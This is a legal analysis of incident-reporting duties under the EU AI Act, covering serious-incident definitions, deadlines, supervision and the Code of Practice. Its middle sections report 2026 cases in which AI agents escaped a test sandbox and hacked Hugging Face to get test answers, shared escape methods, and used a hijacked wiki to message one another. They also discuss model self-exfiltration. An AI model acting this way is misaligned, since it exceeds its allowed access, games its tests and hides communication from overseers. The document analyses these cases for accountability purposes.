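# Corrective-action duties after serious AI incidents under the EU AI Act

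## The laws, the parties and the dates that matter

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Many of them cover what a company must do before it puts an AI product on sale, such as testing and documentation. A smaller group applies after something has gone wrong. The Act defines a serious incident, roughly, as an event that leads to death, serious injury, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment. After such an incident, the company behind the AI must report it, investigate it and take corrective action, meaning any step that removes the fault or its risk, from a software fix to a recall.

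The kind of AI involved determines who owes these duties, to which authority and from what date. As of December 2026, the duties for the most capable general-purpose models already apply, and the European Commission can enforce them. But the parallel duties for AI in sensitive uses such as lending or hiring will not apply to anyone in practice before December 2027, because EU lawmakers postponed the rules they depend on.

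### Who owes the duties

A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. A software firm that sells a credit-scoring program under its own brand is a provider, even if a contractor wrote the code. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity, such as a bank that runs the scoring program on loan applicants. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes at home is not a deployer, because that use is personal.

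The scoring program is also a high-risk AI system. The leasing industry's trade body gives this example in Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026): software that evaluates a person's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. A system can enter the category by either of two routes in Article 6:

- Its use appears in Annex III, a list covering eight areas, among them biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. Article 6(3) exempts systems in these areas that pose no significant risk.
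- It is a regulated product, or a safety-relevant part of one, under the product laws in Annex I, and that product needs an outside safety assessment. Many medical devices qualify.

Most AI systems are not high-risk. When the European Commission prepared the law, it estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

The remaining category is models. A model is the trained component inside a system, and it becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model. That model is a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model because it can serve a wide range of tasks. The most capable of these are GPAI models with systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions and multiplications). Ten thousand chips, each continuously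 performing a million billion operations a second, would pass that threshold in about twelve days. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its autonomy or use of tools.

The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting on other software. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model and is also an AI system, so the rules for both can apply to it.

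### Two tracks

High-risk systems follow the first of two tracks. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor how its system performs in use, and Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents, investigate them and correct what it finds. The report normally goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises products, in the country where the incident occurred. Article 20 requires the provider to fix, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act. Article 26 sets out deployers' duties, including when they must suspend use.

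Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk answer to the AI Office, the department of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Article 55 states their duty much more briefly. They must track and document serious incidents, and report relevant information about them and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55 sets no deadline in days.

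A single event can fall under both tracks. Suppose a start-up builds a hiring tool on another company's model and the tool systematically rejects disabled applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, the start-up would have to report this as the tool's provider. The model's developer might also have to report it, if the model carries systemic risk and contributed to the outcome. An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so the Act's incident rules cover harm it causes mainly through the underlying model.

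### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not specify most of the procedure. The GPAI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of it. Only one of its three chapters, Safety and Security, deals with systemic risk, and "the Code" below refers to that chapter.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. Article 55 binds every provider of a systemic-risk model whether or not it signs, and the Code is one way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance by other methods. The Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a more concrete benefit, which is that the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories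 on whether they follow the Code.

Some EU product rules carry a presumption of conformity, which means that a company following a recognised technical standard counts as compliant unless an authority shows otherwise. The Code carries no such presumption, as lawmakers confirmed in July 2026 in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment, and providers may rely on a code that passes. A signatory that follows the Code faithfully is therefore in a strong position, but the Commission or a court could still find that it had breached Article 55.

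In September 2026 the Commission's list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company may leave out the safety chapter if it neither develops a systemic-risk model nor intends to, so a small firm's name on the list does not prove that it signed that chapter. For developers of the largest models, a full signature does include it. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety chapter and has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright separately. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. Meta had announced beforehand that it would not sign, as Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

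A non-signatory must show that it complies with Article 55 by other adequate means. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its measures with those in the Code and explains the differences. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. The Code therefore serves as a benchmark even for non-signatories, though they may argue that a different measure does the same job.

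### The dates after the Omnibus

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. Guides written before that summer, including parts of the Commission's online FAQ, still show the old dates of August 2026 and August 2027.

| Date | What applies | Position in December 2026 |
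|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers, including Article 55 | Binding |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement against GPAI providers; the AI Office's new role for certain AI systems; Article 73, formally | In force, but Article 73 has no systems to cover yet |
| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Future |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including Articles 20 and 26 | Future |
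| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products under Annex I | Future |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Future |

Article 73 will not cover every product even after the 2028 date. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft. The Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B. The Commission must write equivalents of the Act's monitoring and reporting duties into the separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

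Article 111 covers AI that was on the market before the rules applied. General-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Leading developers replace their models within months, so this extension matters little for the newest ones.

The concession for high-risk systems has no general end date. A system already on the market when its rules start to apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, if one unit was lawfully marketed before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A credit-scoring program launched in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without its provider having to report serious incidents under Article 73. The main exception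 is systems intended for public authorities, which have a 2030 deadline.

If the provider of an exempt system redesigns it after an accident, and the redesign counts as a significant change, the repair brings the system under the full Act. Article 111 contains no explicit exception for safety fixes, so a provider might prefer a small patch to a thorough one.

### Whether Article 73 applies already

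Published sources give different start dates for the duty to report high-risk incidents. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2027 and August 2028. Digital Policy Alert's legal database entry, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, gives 2 August 2026 for AI in products under Annex I, Section A, and states that the Omnibus brought that date forward.

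The disagreement comes from the drafting of Article 113, which sets the Act's timetable. The general rule is that the Act applies from 2 August 2026, and every other date is an exception. The exception that the Omnibus rewrote delays Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which include Articles 6, 20 and 26. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and none of the exceptions mentions it. On the wording alone, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026.

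The argument that the date for products is now earlier also has a basis in the text. The old exception postponed Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations" to August 2027, a phrase broad enough to include incident reports about AI in products. The new exception lists only the three sections. This was probably deliberate, since the Commission's November 2025 proposal already limited the delay to those sections.

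Article 73 can apply before any provider is subject to its duties. It covers providers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk. Annex III does not change this, because its list refers back to Article 6(2).

Article 111 independently leads to the same result. It exempts operators of older high-risk systems from the whole Act except the outright prohibitions, so Article 73 does not apply to them either. This exemption would hold even if an authority treated a hiring tool as high-risk today because its use plainly appears in Annex III. The one uncertainty is the cutoff date. Article 111 refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", but parts of that chapter apply from different dates. Section 4, on the bodies that certify products, has applied since August 2025. Recital 39 refers to systems marketed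 before "the relevant provisions" apply, which suggests that the cutoff is the date for each type of system.

The better view is that Article 73 is formally in force but does not apply in practice to Annex III uses until 2 December 2027 or to products until 2 August 2028. Lawmakers seem to have assumed this. They set August 2028 as the date for the machinery equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 expressly to avoid a legal gap and to match the start of the high-risk rules. If a credit-scoring system causes serious harm this month, Article 73 does not require its provider to report it, although other laws, such as those on data protection or medical devices, may.

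### Which authority supervises whom

Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, supervises general-purpose AI models. National authorities were mainly responsible for supervising AI systems, but the Omnibus moved a large group of these systems to the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had exclusive competence over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model or belongs to the same corporate group as its developer. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under EU law.

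If a model developer sells a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If an unrelated start-up builds a similar tool on the same model, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises only the model. National authorities supervise the employers that use either tool, unless those employers belong to the provider's corporate group.

Some AI systems remain under national authorities even when the same company made both the system and its underlying model. These are AI in Annex I products, AI for critical infrastructure and for the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. For example, a medical device remains under the national authority even if its maker also trained the model inside it.

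The division determines where an incident report goes. Under the new Article 75(1a), providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision will report serious incidents to the AI Office, with the same deadlines as under Article 73. The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority of the country where the provider, or its legal representative, is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred. If a system from a provider based in Ireland injures someone in Portugal, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority, but the paragraph contains no rule about informing the Portuguese one.

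A national authority that has good grounds to suspect a breach by a company supervised by the AI Office can still ask the AI Office to assess the case. The AI Office must answer within four months, either announcing that it will act or explaining why it won't. In June 2026, only nine of the 27 Member States had fully designated the authorities that the Act requires, according to the trade outlet Forkast.

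## Deciding whether an event is a serious incident

An AI product can fail badly without its provider owing anyone a report. The reporting duties begin only when the event is a serious incident. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines this as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
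- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act explains little of this wording, and DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry criticism of its vague terms. The most detailed explanation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers high-risk systems but not general-purpose models. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). But in May 2026 the Commission's consultation page, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), still offered only the draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since. The Omnibus made a final version much less urgent by postponing the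 high-risk rules. The draft is not binding, but it shows the Commission's current thinking.

### The four kinds of harm

The Commission borrowed its criteria for serious harm to health from EU guidance on medical devices. They include a life-threatening illness, even temporary impairment of a body function, a hospital stay, and medical treatment to prevent such an illness or impairment. A psychological illness counts if it keeps the person from significant activities such as ordinary daily functioning. Severe delusions brought on by a chatbot could therefore qualify without physical injury.

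Critical infrastructure means the facilities, networks and other assets that an essential service needs, such as a power grid. Its disruption must be both serious and irreversible to count as a serious incident. If an AI system's error blacks out a city for two days and the grid then recovers fully, the disruption is serious but not irreversible, so it does not qualify on this ground. It would qualify if the error had destroyed a substation that takes years to replace, or had wiped patient records that a hospital cannot reconstruct. If a patient died because of the two-day blackout, that would also be a serious incident, because death is a separate listed harm. The Commission wants an initial report even when nobody yet knows whether a disruption is irreversible.

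The operator may already have reported the blackout under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. That report does not settle whether the blackout is a serious incident under the AI Act, because NIS2 also covers reversible disruptions and some that were merely possible.

The fundamental-rights category is the only one of the four without the word "serious", so read literally it could cover a single job rejection that breaches EU discrimination law. The Commission prefers to require reports only for infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale", because it worries that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. Its examples of reportable infringements are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods,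 and a biometric system that often misidentifies people from some ethnic groups.

The Commission has a point, since Article 73 concerns only serious incidents. But the definition doesn't include the words "on a large scale", and a court could conclude that lawmakers deliberately left "serious" out of this category when they wrote it into the other three. A provider that files no report because only one applicant suffered discrimination is therefore taking a legal risk. An infringement that affects people in several Member States may also be a "widespread infringement", which shortens the reporting deadline, but in the Commission's view it must first qualify as a serious incident.

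The Commission's draft treats damage to property as serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose and the loss exceeds 5% of the purchase price. Damage to a €200,000 industrial robot would therefore have to exceed €10,000. The draft also considers cultural value, effects on people's livelihoods and whether the damage is permanent. These criteria suit physical goods better than computer systems or data, so they are awkward to apply to a hack.

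For environmental damage, the Commission's draft refers to existing EU laws on environmental liability and crime. The relevant factors are the site's prior condition and the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage. This part of the draft is unfinished, and its list of examples ends with an empty placeholder.

### The causal link

The Act covers both incidents and malfunctions, but the Commission gives the difference little weight. A malfunction is a failure to perform as intended or as described in the provider's technical documentation. The Commission's draft guidance gives broad examples of both: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. Almost any fault qualifies, so whether an event is a serious incident usually depends on the harm and its cause.

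The Commission tests causation by asking whether the harm would have occurred in the same form without the AI's failure. It is enough that the harm would probably not have happened without the failure.

A human decision between an AI system's failure and the harm does not break the causal link. In one of the Commission's examples, a system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result and makes a wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. The system caused that harm indirectly. In another example, a system wrongly rates a patient as low-risk and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. If the doctor would have missed the condition anyway, there is no causal link.

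The Commission also gives the example of a credit-scoring system that wrongly flags someone as unreliable, and a lender then refuses the loan. This illustrates indirect causation, but a refused loan is not one of the four listed harms. It would count as a serious incident only if it involved a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and the Commission reads that category as requiring a large-scale breach.

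The draft excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use or from users' unexpected errors, but it still covers misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. If doctors under time pressure predictably accept a system's output without checking it, the provider would struggle to argue that this was unexpected.

The test is harder to apply to gradual or combined effects. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* discusses a cyberattack, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, that a state-linked attacker split into tasks that each looked innocent to Anthropic's model, Claude. The harm came from the tasks combined, so no single malfunction stands out as the cause. The article argues that the draft guidance does not clearly make such an event reportable and calls for the final guidance to expressly cover cumulative incidents.

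### How the test changes for models

Article 3(49) refers to failures of an AI system, but Article 55 requires reports about models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore treat any incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose AI model as a serious incident if it leads to one of the four kinds of harm listed in Article 3(49).

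The Commission also adds a fifth category, serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure. These include cyberattacks, theft of the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training and needed to run the model), and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own parameters out of secure storage. Such a breach counts even if it causes none of the four listed harms. The Commission justifies the addition on the grounds that these breaches affect two other duties in Article 55, limiting systemic risk and keeping the model secure.

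The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) words this category slightly differently. Its Measure 9.3 applies when a model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to a serious cybersecurity breach, which plainly covers a model that attacks another company. The guidelines are less clear, because a breach "related to the model" could mean only an attack on the model or its developer. Measure 9.3 also specifies that serious harm to health can be mental.

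The fifth category is open to legal challenge. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions take priority over competing readings, and Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity. A provider could therefore argue that a cybersecurity breach that causes none of the four harms is not a serious incident. This argument would be of little use to a signatory to the Code, which has undertaken to report such breaches. A non-signatory is freer to make it, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Neither the guidelines nor the Code defines how bad a breach must be to count as serious.

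### Near misses

The AI Act does not use the term "near miss", but the Code defines it as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If an agent tries to break into a hospital's network and the hospital's defences stop it, nobody is harmed and no breach occurs, so the developer does not have to file an incident report.

The Code gives near misses a role in four places:

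- Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must reassess its Framework if near misses are likely to indicate that a model's systemic risk is not acceptable.
- Under Measure 2.1, it takes near misses into account when it identifies the systemic risks that a model could pose.
- Measure 7.6 includes near misses among the grounds for updating a Model Report.
- Under Measure 9.2(9), a report on a serious incident must include connected patterns that the signatory found while monitoring the model, such as data on near misses.

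The first three measures also cover similar models, meaning those with materially similar capabilities and tendencies, so a signatory cannot ignore a near miss merely because it happened to a competitor. However, the AI Office may not learn of a near miss until months later, from a revised document or from the report on a more serious event.

### Three OpenAI events of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's agents acted on outside websites and systems in ways the company had not intended. Three of these events show how much the cybersecurity category affects whether an event counts as a serious incident.

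| Event | Harm listed in Article 3(49) | Serious cybersecurity breach | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | None apparent | Yes | Yes |
| Posts on a German-language wiki | None apparent | Doubtful | Sources conflict |
| RubyGems episode | None apparent | Depends on disputed facts | None as of 18 September |

Hugging Face runs a public platform for AI models and datasets. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI had been running an internal cybersecurity test. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that a model escaped from its closed test environment, gained internet access and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure to get the test answers.

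This is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, and it fits Measure 9.3 of the Code well. The four listed harms are weaker grounds for calling it a serious incident. Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, and nothing suggests an irreversible disruption. If the agents obtained personal data, the fundamental-rights category might apply, though the Commission reads it as covering only large infringements. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

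The wiki incident is harder to classify. For two months, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. They stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, observes that the event fits neither of the Code's categories for security breaches and serious harm. The Commission's test for property damage does not help much either, because thousands of unwanted posts may make a wiki useless, but a free website has no purchase price to measure the loss against.

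The event could reasonably count as a near miss. Küsters describes how agents in the Hugging Face case used an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems to share attack methods, including ways out of the test environment. A similar channel on a public website could plausibly have led to a breach too.

It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier was asked about the wiki and confirmed that a report had arrived, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which relied on Reuters. On 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki incident.

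Both accounts appear to come from the same statement, in which Regnier warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". In the remarks TNW quotes, Regnier does not say which incident the report concerned. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, which would reconcile the two accounts, but this is a guess. The Commission keeps such reports confidential, so outsiders cannot check.

RubyGems is an online registry of software components for the Ruby programming language. In September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the episode and was in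 contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report.

The known facts do not establish that the AI Act required a report, although *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes this case as a failure to submit one. If OpenAI's account is right, there was nothing to report. If the researchers are right, the duty to report depends on whether the attempt succeeded and how much damage it did, since a failed attack would be a near miss. Euractiv notes that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report, and infers from the known cases that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly.

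In all three cases, outsiders made the event public before OpenAI did. This matters because the provider applies the definition first. If it decides that an event does not meet the definition, or never notices the event, the AI Office has nothing to check until someone else discloses it.

### Models that are still in testing

The Hugging Face breach also raises the question of whether the AI Act applied to the models at all. According to an OpenAI technical report quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an internal-only research model "had the broadest confirmed role". Two exemptions could cover such a model. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service.

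Article 2(6) is probably the weaker defence for a commercial developer, because research must be the model's only purpose and companies usually test models to release them or improve their products. Academics cannot always rely on the exemption either. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish their work on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face may come under the Act, despite the Act's stated commitment not to interfere with scientific research.

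Article 2(8) fits the facts better, and Küsters concludes from it that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the reporting duty. The model was unreleased, the test was internal, and Article 55 applies to providers of models that are on the market. He considers the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, he points out that independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations.

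Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3(57) defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. An agent that attacks a real company is acting in the real world, but OpenAI's models got out of a test that was supposed to be closed, and OpenAI had not planned a trial of this kind. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the Act needs an update for this situation.

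The Commission told Soares that the Act's duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the main stage of training, until its retirement, and so cover models before release. The Code's reporting commitment likewise covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which would weaken any claim by a signatory such as OpenAI that pre-release incidents are exempt. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities that Article 2 excludes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing.

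The Commission's strongest argument is that, under its guidelines, everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run is one model. If a company has released one version and is testing another from the same run, the model is already on the market, so Article 2(8), which exempts testing before release, no longer fits. The argument does not work for a model from a new training run if the company has not released any version of it.

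Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be, so that reporting depends on luck. For example, it could depend on which models were involved. Arnold and Llerena describe the agents as built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market when the agents acted, Article 55 applied because of its part in the breach, whatever the status of the other model. Had the unreleased model acted alone, OpenAI could have relied on Article 2(8), even if Hugging Face had suffered the same attack.

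Andrš gives the best reply, arguing that companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act. The Commission's guidelines support her. They treat a model as on the market once its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that relies on an unreleased model to write the code for its commercial products might meet that condition. The Act also imposes at least one duty before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk, and it may learn this before training ends.

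This reply only partly closes the gap, because a model from a separate training run that a company uses only for experiments would probably remain outside the reporting duty, however much damage it did after escaping. OpenAI's decision to report the Hugging Face breach does not settle the legal question either, since a company may report as a precaution.

### OpenAI's framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour

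OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that its models had acted in ways nobody intended. Constantin reports that the company said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such events. According to Euractiv, OpenAI announced a new internal framework on 16 September for reporting misalignment faster and disclosed further cases.

The framework starts from how a model behaved instead of the harm that Article 3(49) requires, so it can cover events below the legal threshold, such as agents taking over an abandoned website without causing measurable damage. The disclosures could also have legal consequences for other companies, because signatories of the Code with similar models may have to consider a published case in their own risk assessments if it amounts to a near miss.

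OpenAI adopted the framework voluntarily, and publishing a case under it does not replace a report to the AI Office where Article 55 requires one. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still said that companies themselves decide how, when and what to report after such events. By then the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

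## Filing the report while the facts are incomplete

After a serious incident, a provider has between two and 15 days to file its first report. Finding out why an AI system failed usually takes longer, so most first reports will be incomplete. EU law allows for this by having the provider report what it knows by the deadline, then correct and complete the report as its investigation proceeds.

### What starts the clock

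Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. It must report no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, even if it has not yet established either. Suppose an emergency service tells a software company on 1 March that its program ranked a heart attack as a minor complaint and that the caller suffered lasting injury. The company must report by 16 March, but if its engineers conclude on 4 March that the program probably delayed the caller's treatment, it must report then. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause, and within 10 days at the latest.

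The 15-day reporting period is more sensibly read as starting when the provider knows of the harm and of its AI system's possible role in it. A provider could argue that it is not "aware" of a serious incident until it has confirmed that the system led to the harm, since the event only counts as a serious incident if it did. But once the provider has confirmed the link, it must report immediately anyway, so that reading would make the 15-day limit almost useless.

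The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), the template that accompanied the draft guidance, leaves some doubt about when the reporting deadline starts to run. It has one field for the date of detection and another for the "awareness date of reportability", apparently the day the provider realised it had to report. Article 73 does not mention reportability, so a provider that counts from that day is taking a risk.

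For signatories of the Code, the reporting period starts on the day they become aware that their model was involved in the incident. A reasonably likely causal link is enough, even without proof. If a company announces that an unknown AI agent has broken into its network, the period starts for a model developer when it finds log entries tying the attack to its own model, not when the company makes the announcement.

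### The deadlines

| Event or report | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Measure 9.3 of the Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
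| Updates | No fixed interval | At least every four weeks until resolution |
| Final report | No fixed date | Within 60 days of resolution |

The Article 73 deadlines will matter in practice only from December 2027 or August 2028, while those in the Code already apply to signatories. The Code's deadlines are presumably in calendar days, because the Code specifies "business days" elsewhere. A developer that discovers a breach on the Thursday before Easter would therefore have to report it by the following Tuesday. Measure 9.3 allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define. Article 73 has no such exception.

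For a developer that has not signed the Code, the only time limit is "without undue delay" in Article 55(1)(c). Reporting a cyberattack on day six would not automatically breach it, but the developer might have to explain why it needed longer than its competitors. Recital 115 uses the same phrase and refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". "Development" supports the Commission's view that the duty covers models in testing, although a recital only guides interpretation and cannot override the exemptions in Article 2.

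Some incidents also fall under other EU laws with faster deadlines. NIS2, the cybersecurity directive, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. To limit duplication, Article 73(9) of the AI Act requires providers of Annex III systems that already have equivalent reporting duties to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

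The European Commission applies this exception broadly in its draft guidance. Because NIS2 covers sectors such as electricity and water, the Commission concludes that the AI Act requires providers of AI for those sectors to report only rights breaches. Its example is a system that rations electricity during shortages and systematically cuts off low-income areas. On this reading, the two-day deadline for infrastructure disruption would hardly ever apply to the AI systems most likely to cause such disruption.

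The wording of Article 73(9) is narrower because it depends on whether the provider itself is subject to the other law. A software firm that sells a control system to a power company may not be subject to NIS2, even though the power company is. The power company's NIS2 report therefore might not replace the firm's own report under the AI Act.

### Why an incomplete report is better than a late one

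Under Article 73(5), a provider "may" file an incomplete initial report if necessary to report on time, but must follow it with a complete one. The Commission's draft states that the provider should file the incomplete report in that case. The Commission sees incident reports as an early-warning system that lets authorities spot dangerous patterns and act on them.

The authority's seven-day deadline for taking appropriate measures also starts when it receives the report, and national authorities must immediately inform the Commission of any serious incident. If 40 emergency services use the program that misjudged the heart attack, the other 39 need a warning long before the provider can explain the error.

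Early reports may be wrong or contain too little information for an authority to use, and each one takes staff away from the investigation. The Commission also expects providers to respond to authorities within 24 hours, which could strain a small company. But a provider that reports on suspicion can later close the case. The high-risk template includes a final report for a "non-reportable incident", in which the provider explains why the event did not meet the definition.

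The place where an incident occurred determines which country's authority should receive the report. If the provider doesn't know where that was, the Commission's draft uses the deployer's place of business instead.

### What the report must contain

Measure 9.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists nine items, of which the initial report must cover seven:

- when the incident began and ended, at least approximately
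- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events behind it
- which model was involved
- what material exists to show the model's involvement
- what the signatory has done or plans to do in response
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The root-cause analysis and any patterns from monitoring that are connected to the incident can come later, but the final report must cover all nine items. A signatory that lacks some of the information must say so in its report, so the AI Office can see what is missing.

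A signatory could fill in several of these items from a newspaper article. The chain of events is harder, because the signatory has to reconstruct what the model did and in what order. The root-cause analysis takes the most work, because it must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. The signatory cannot write this without investigating, and Measure 9.2 separately requires it to investigate causes and effects to inform its systemic risk assessment.

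The item on the signatory's response is much weaker, because it covers what the signatory has done or will do, "if anything". A signatory could report that it plans no action, and the report would still be complete. Any obligation to fix the problem has to come from other parts of the Code.

The Commission published a separate template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) says the template's fields match the information in the Code's reporting commitment. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm network act legal, remarks that one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which implies that the template has none. This is a small flaw, but the AI Office may receive a new version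 every four weeks and needs to know which one is current.

The high-risk template does have such a field. It also has one for the expected date of the next report, which partly makes up for the lack of fixed intervals in Article 73. Three other entries push the provider to investigate:

- In an initial or follow-up report, it gives its preliminary findings and lists the further investigations it intends to carry out.
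- In a final report on a serious incident, it sets out possible root causes and its conclusion.
- It states whether it has reviewed its risk assessment. If it hasn't, it must give a reason, and if it has, it must state whether the assessment is still adequate.

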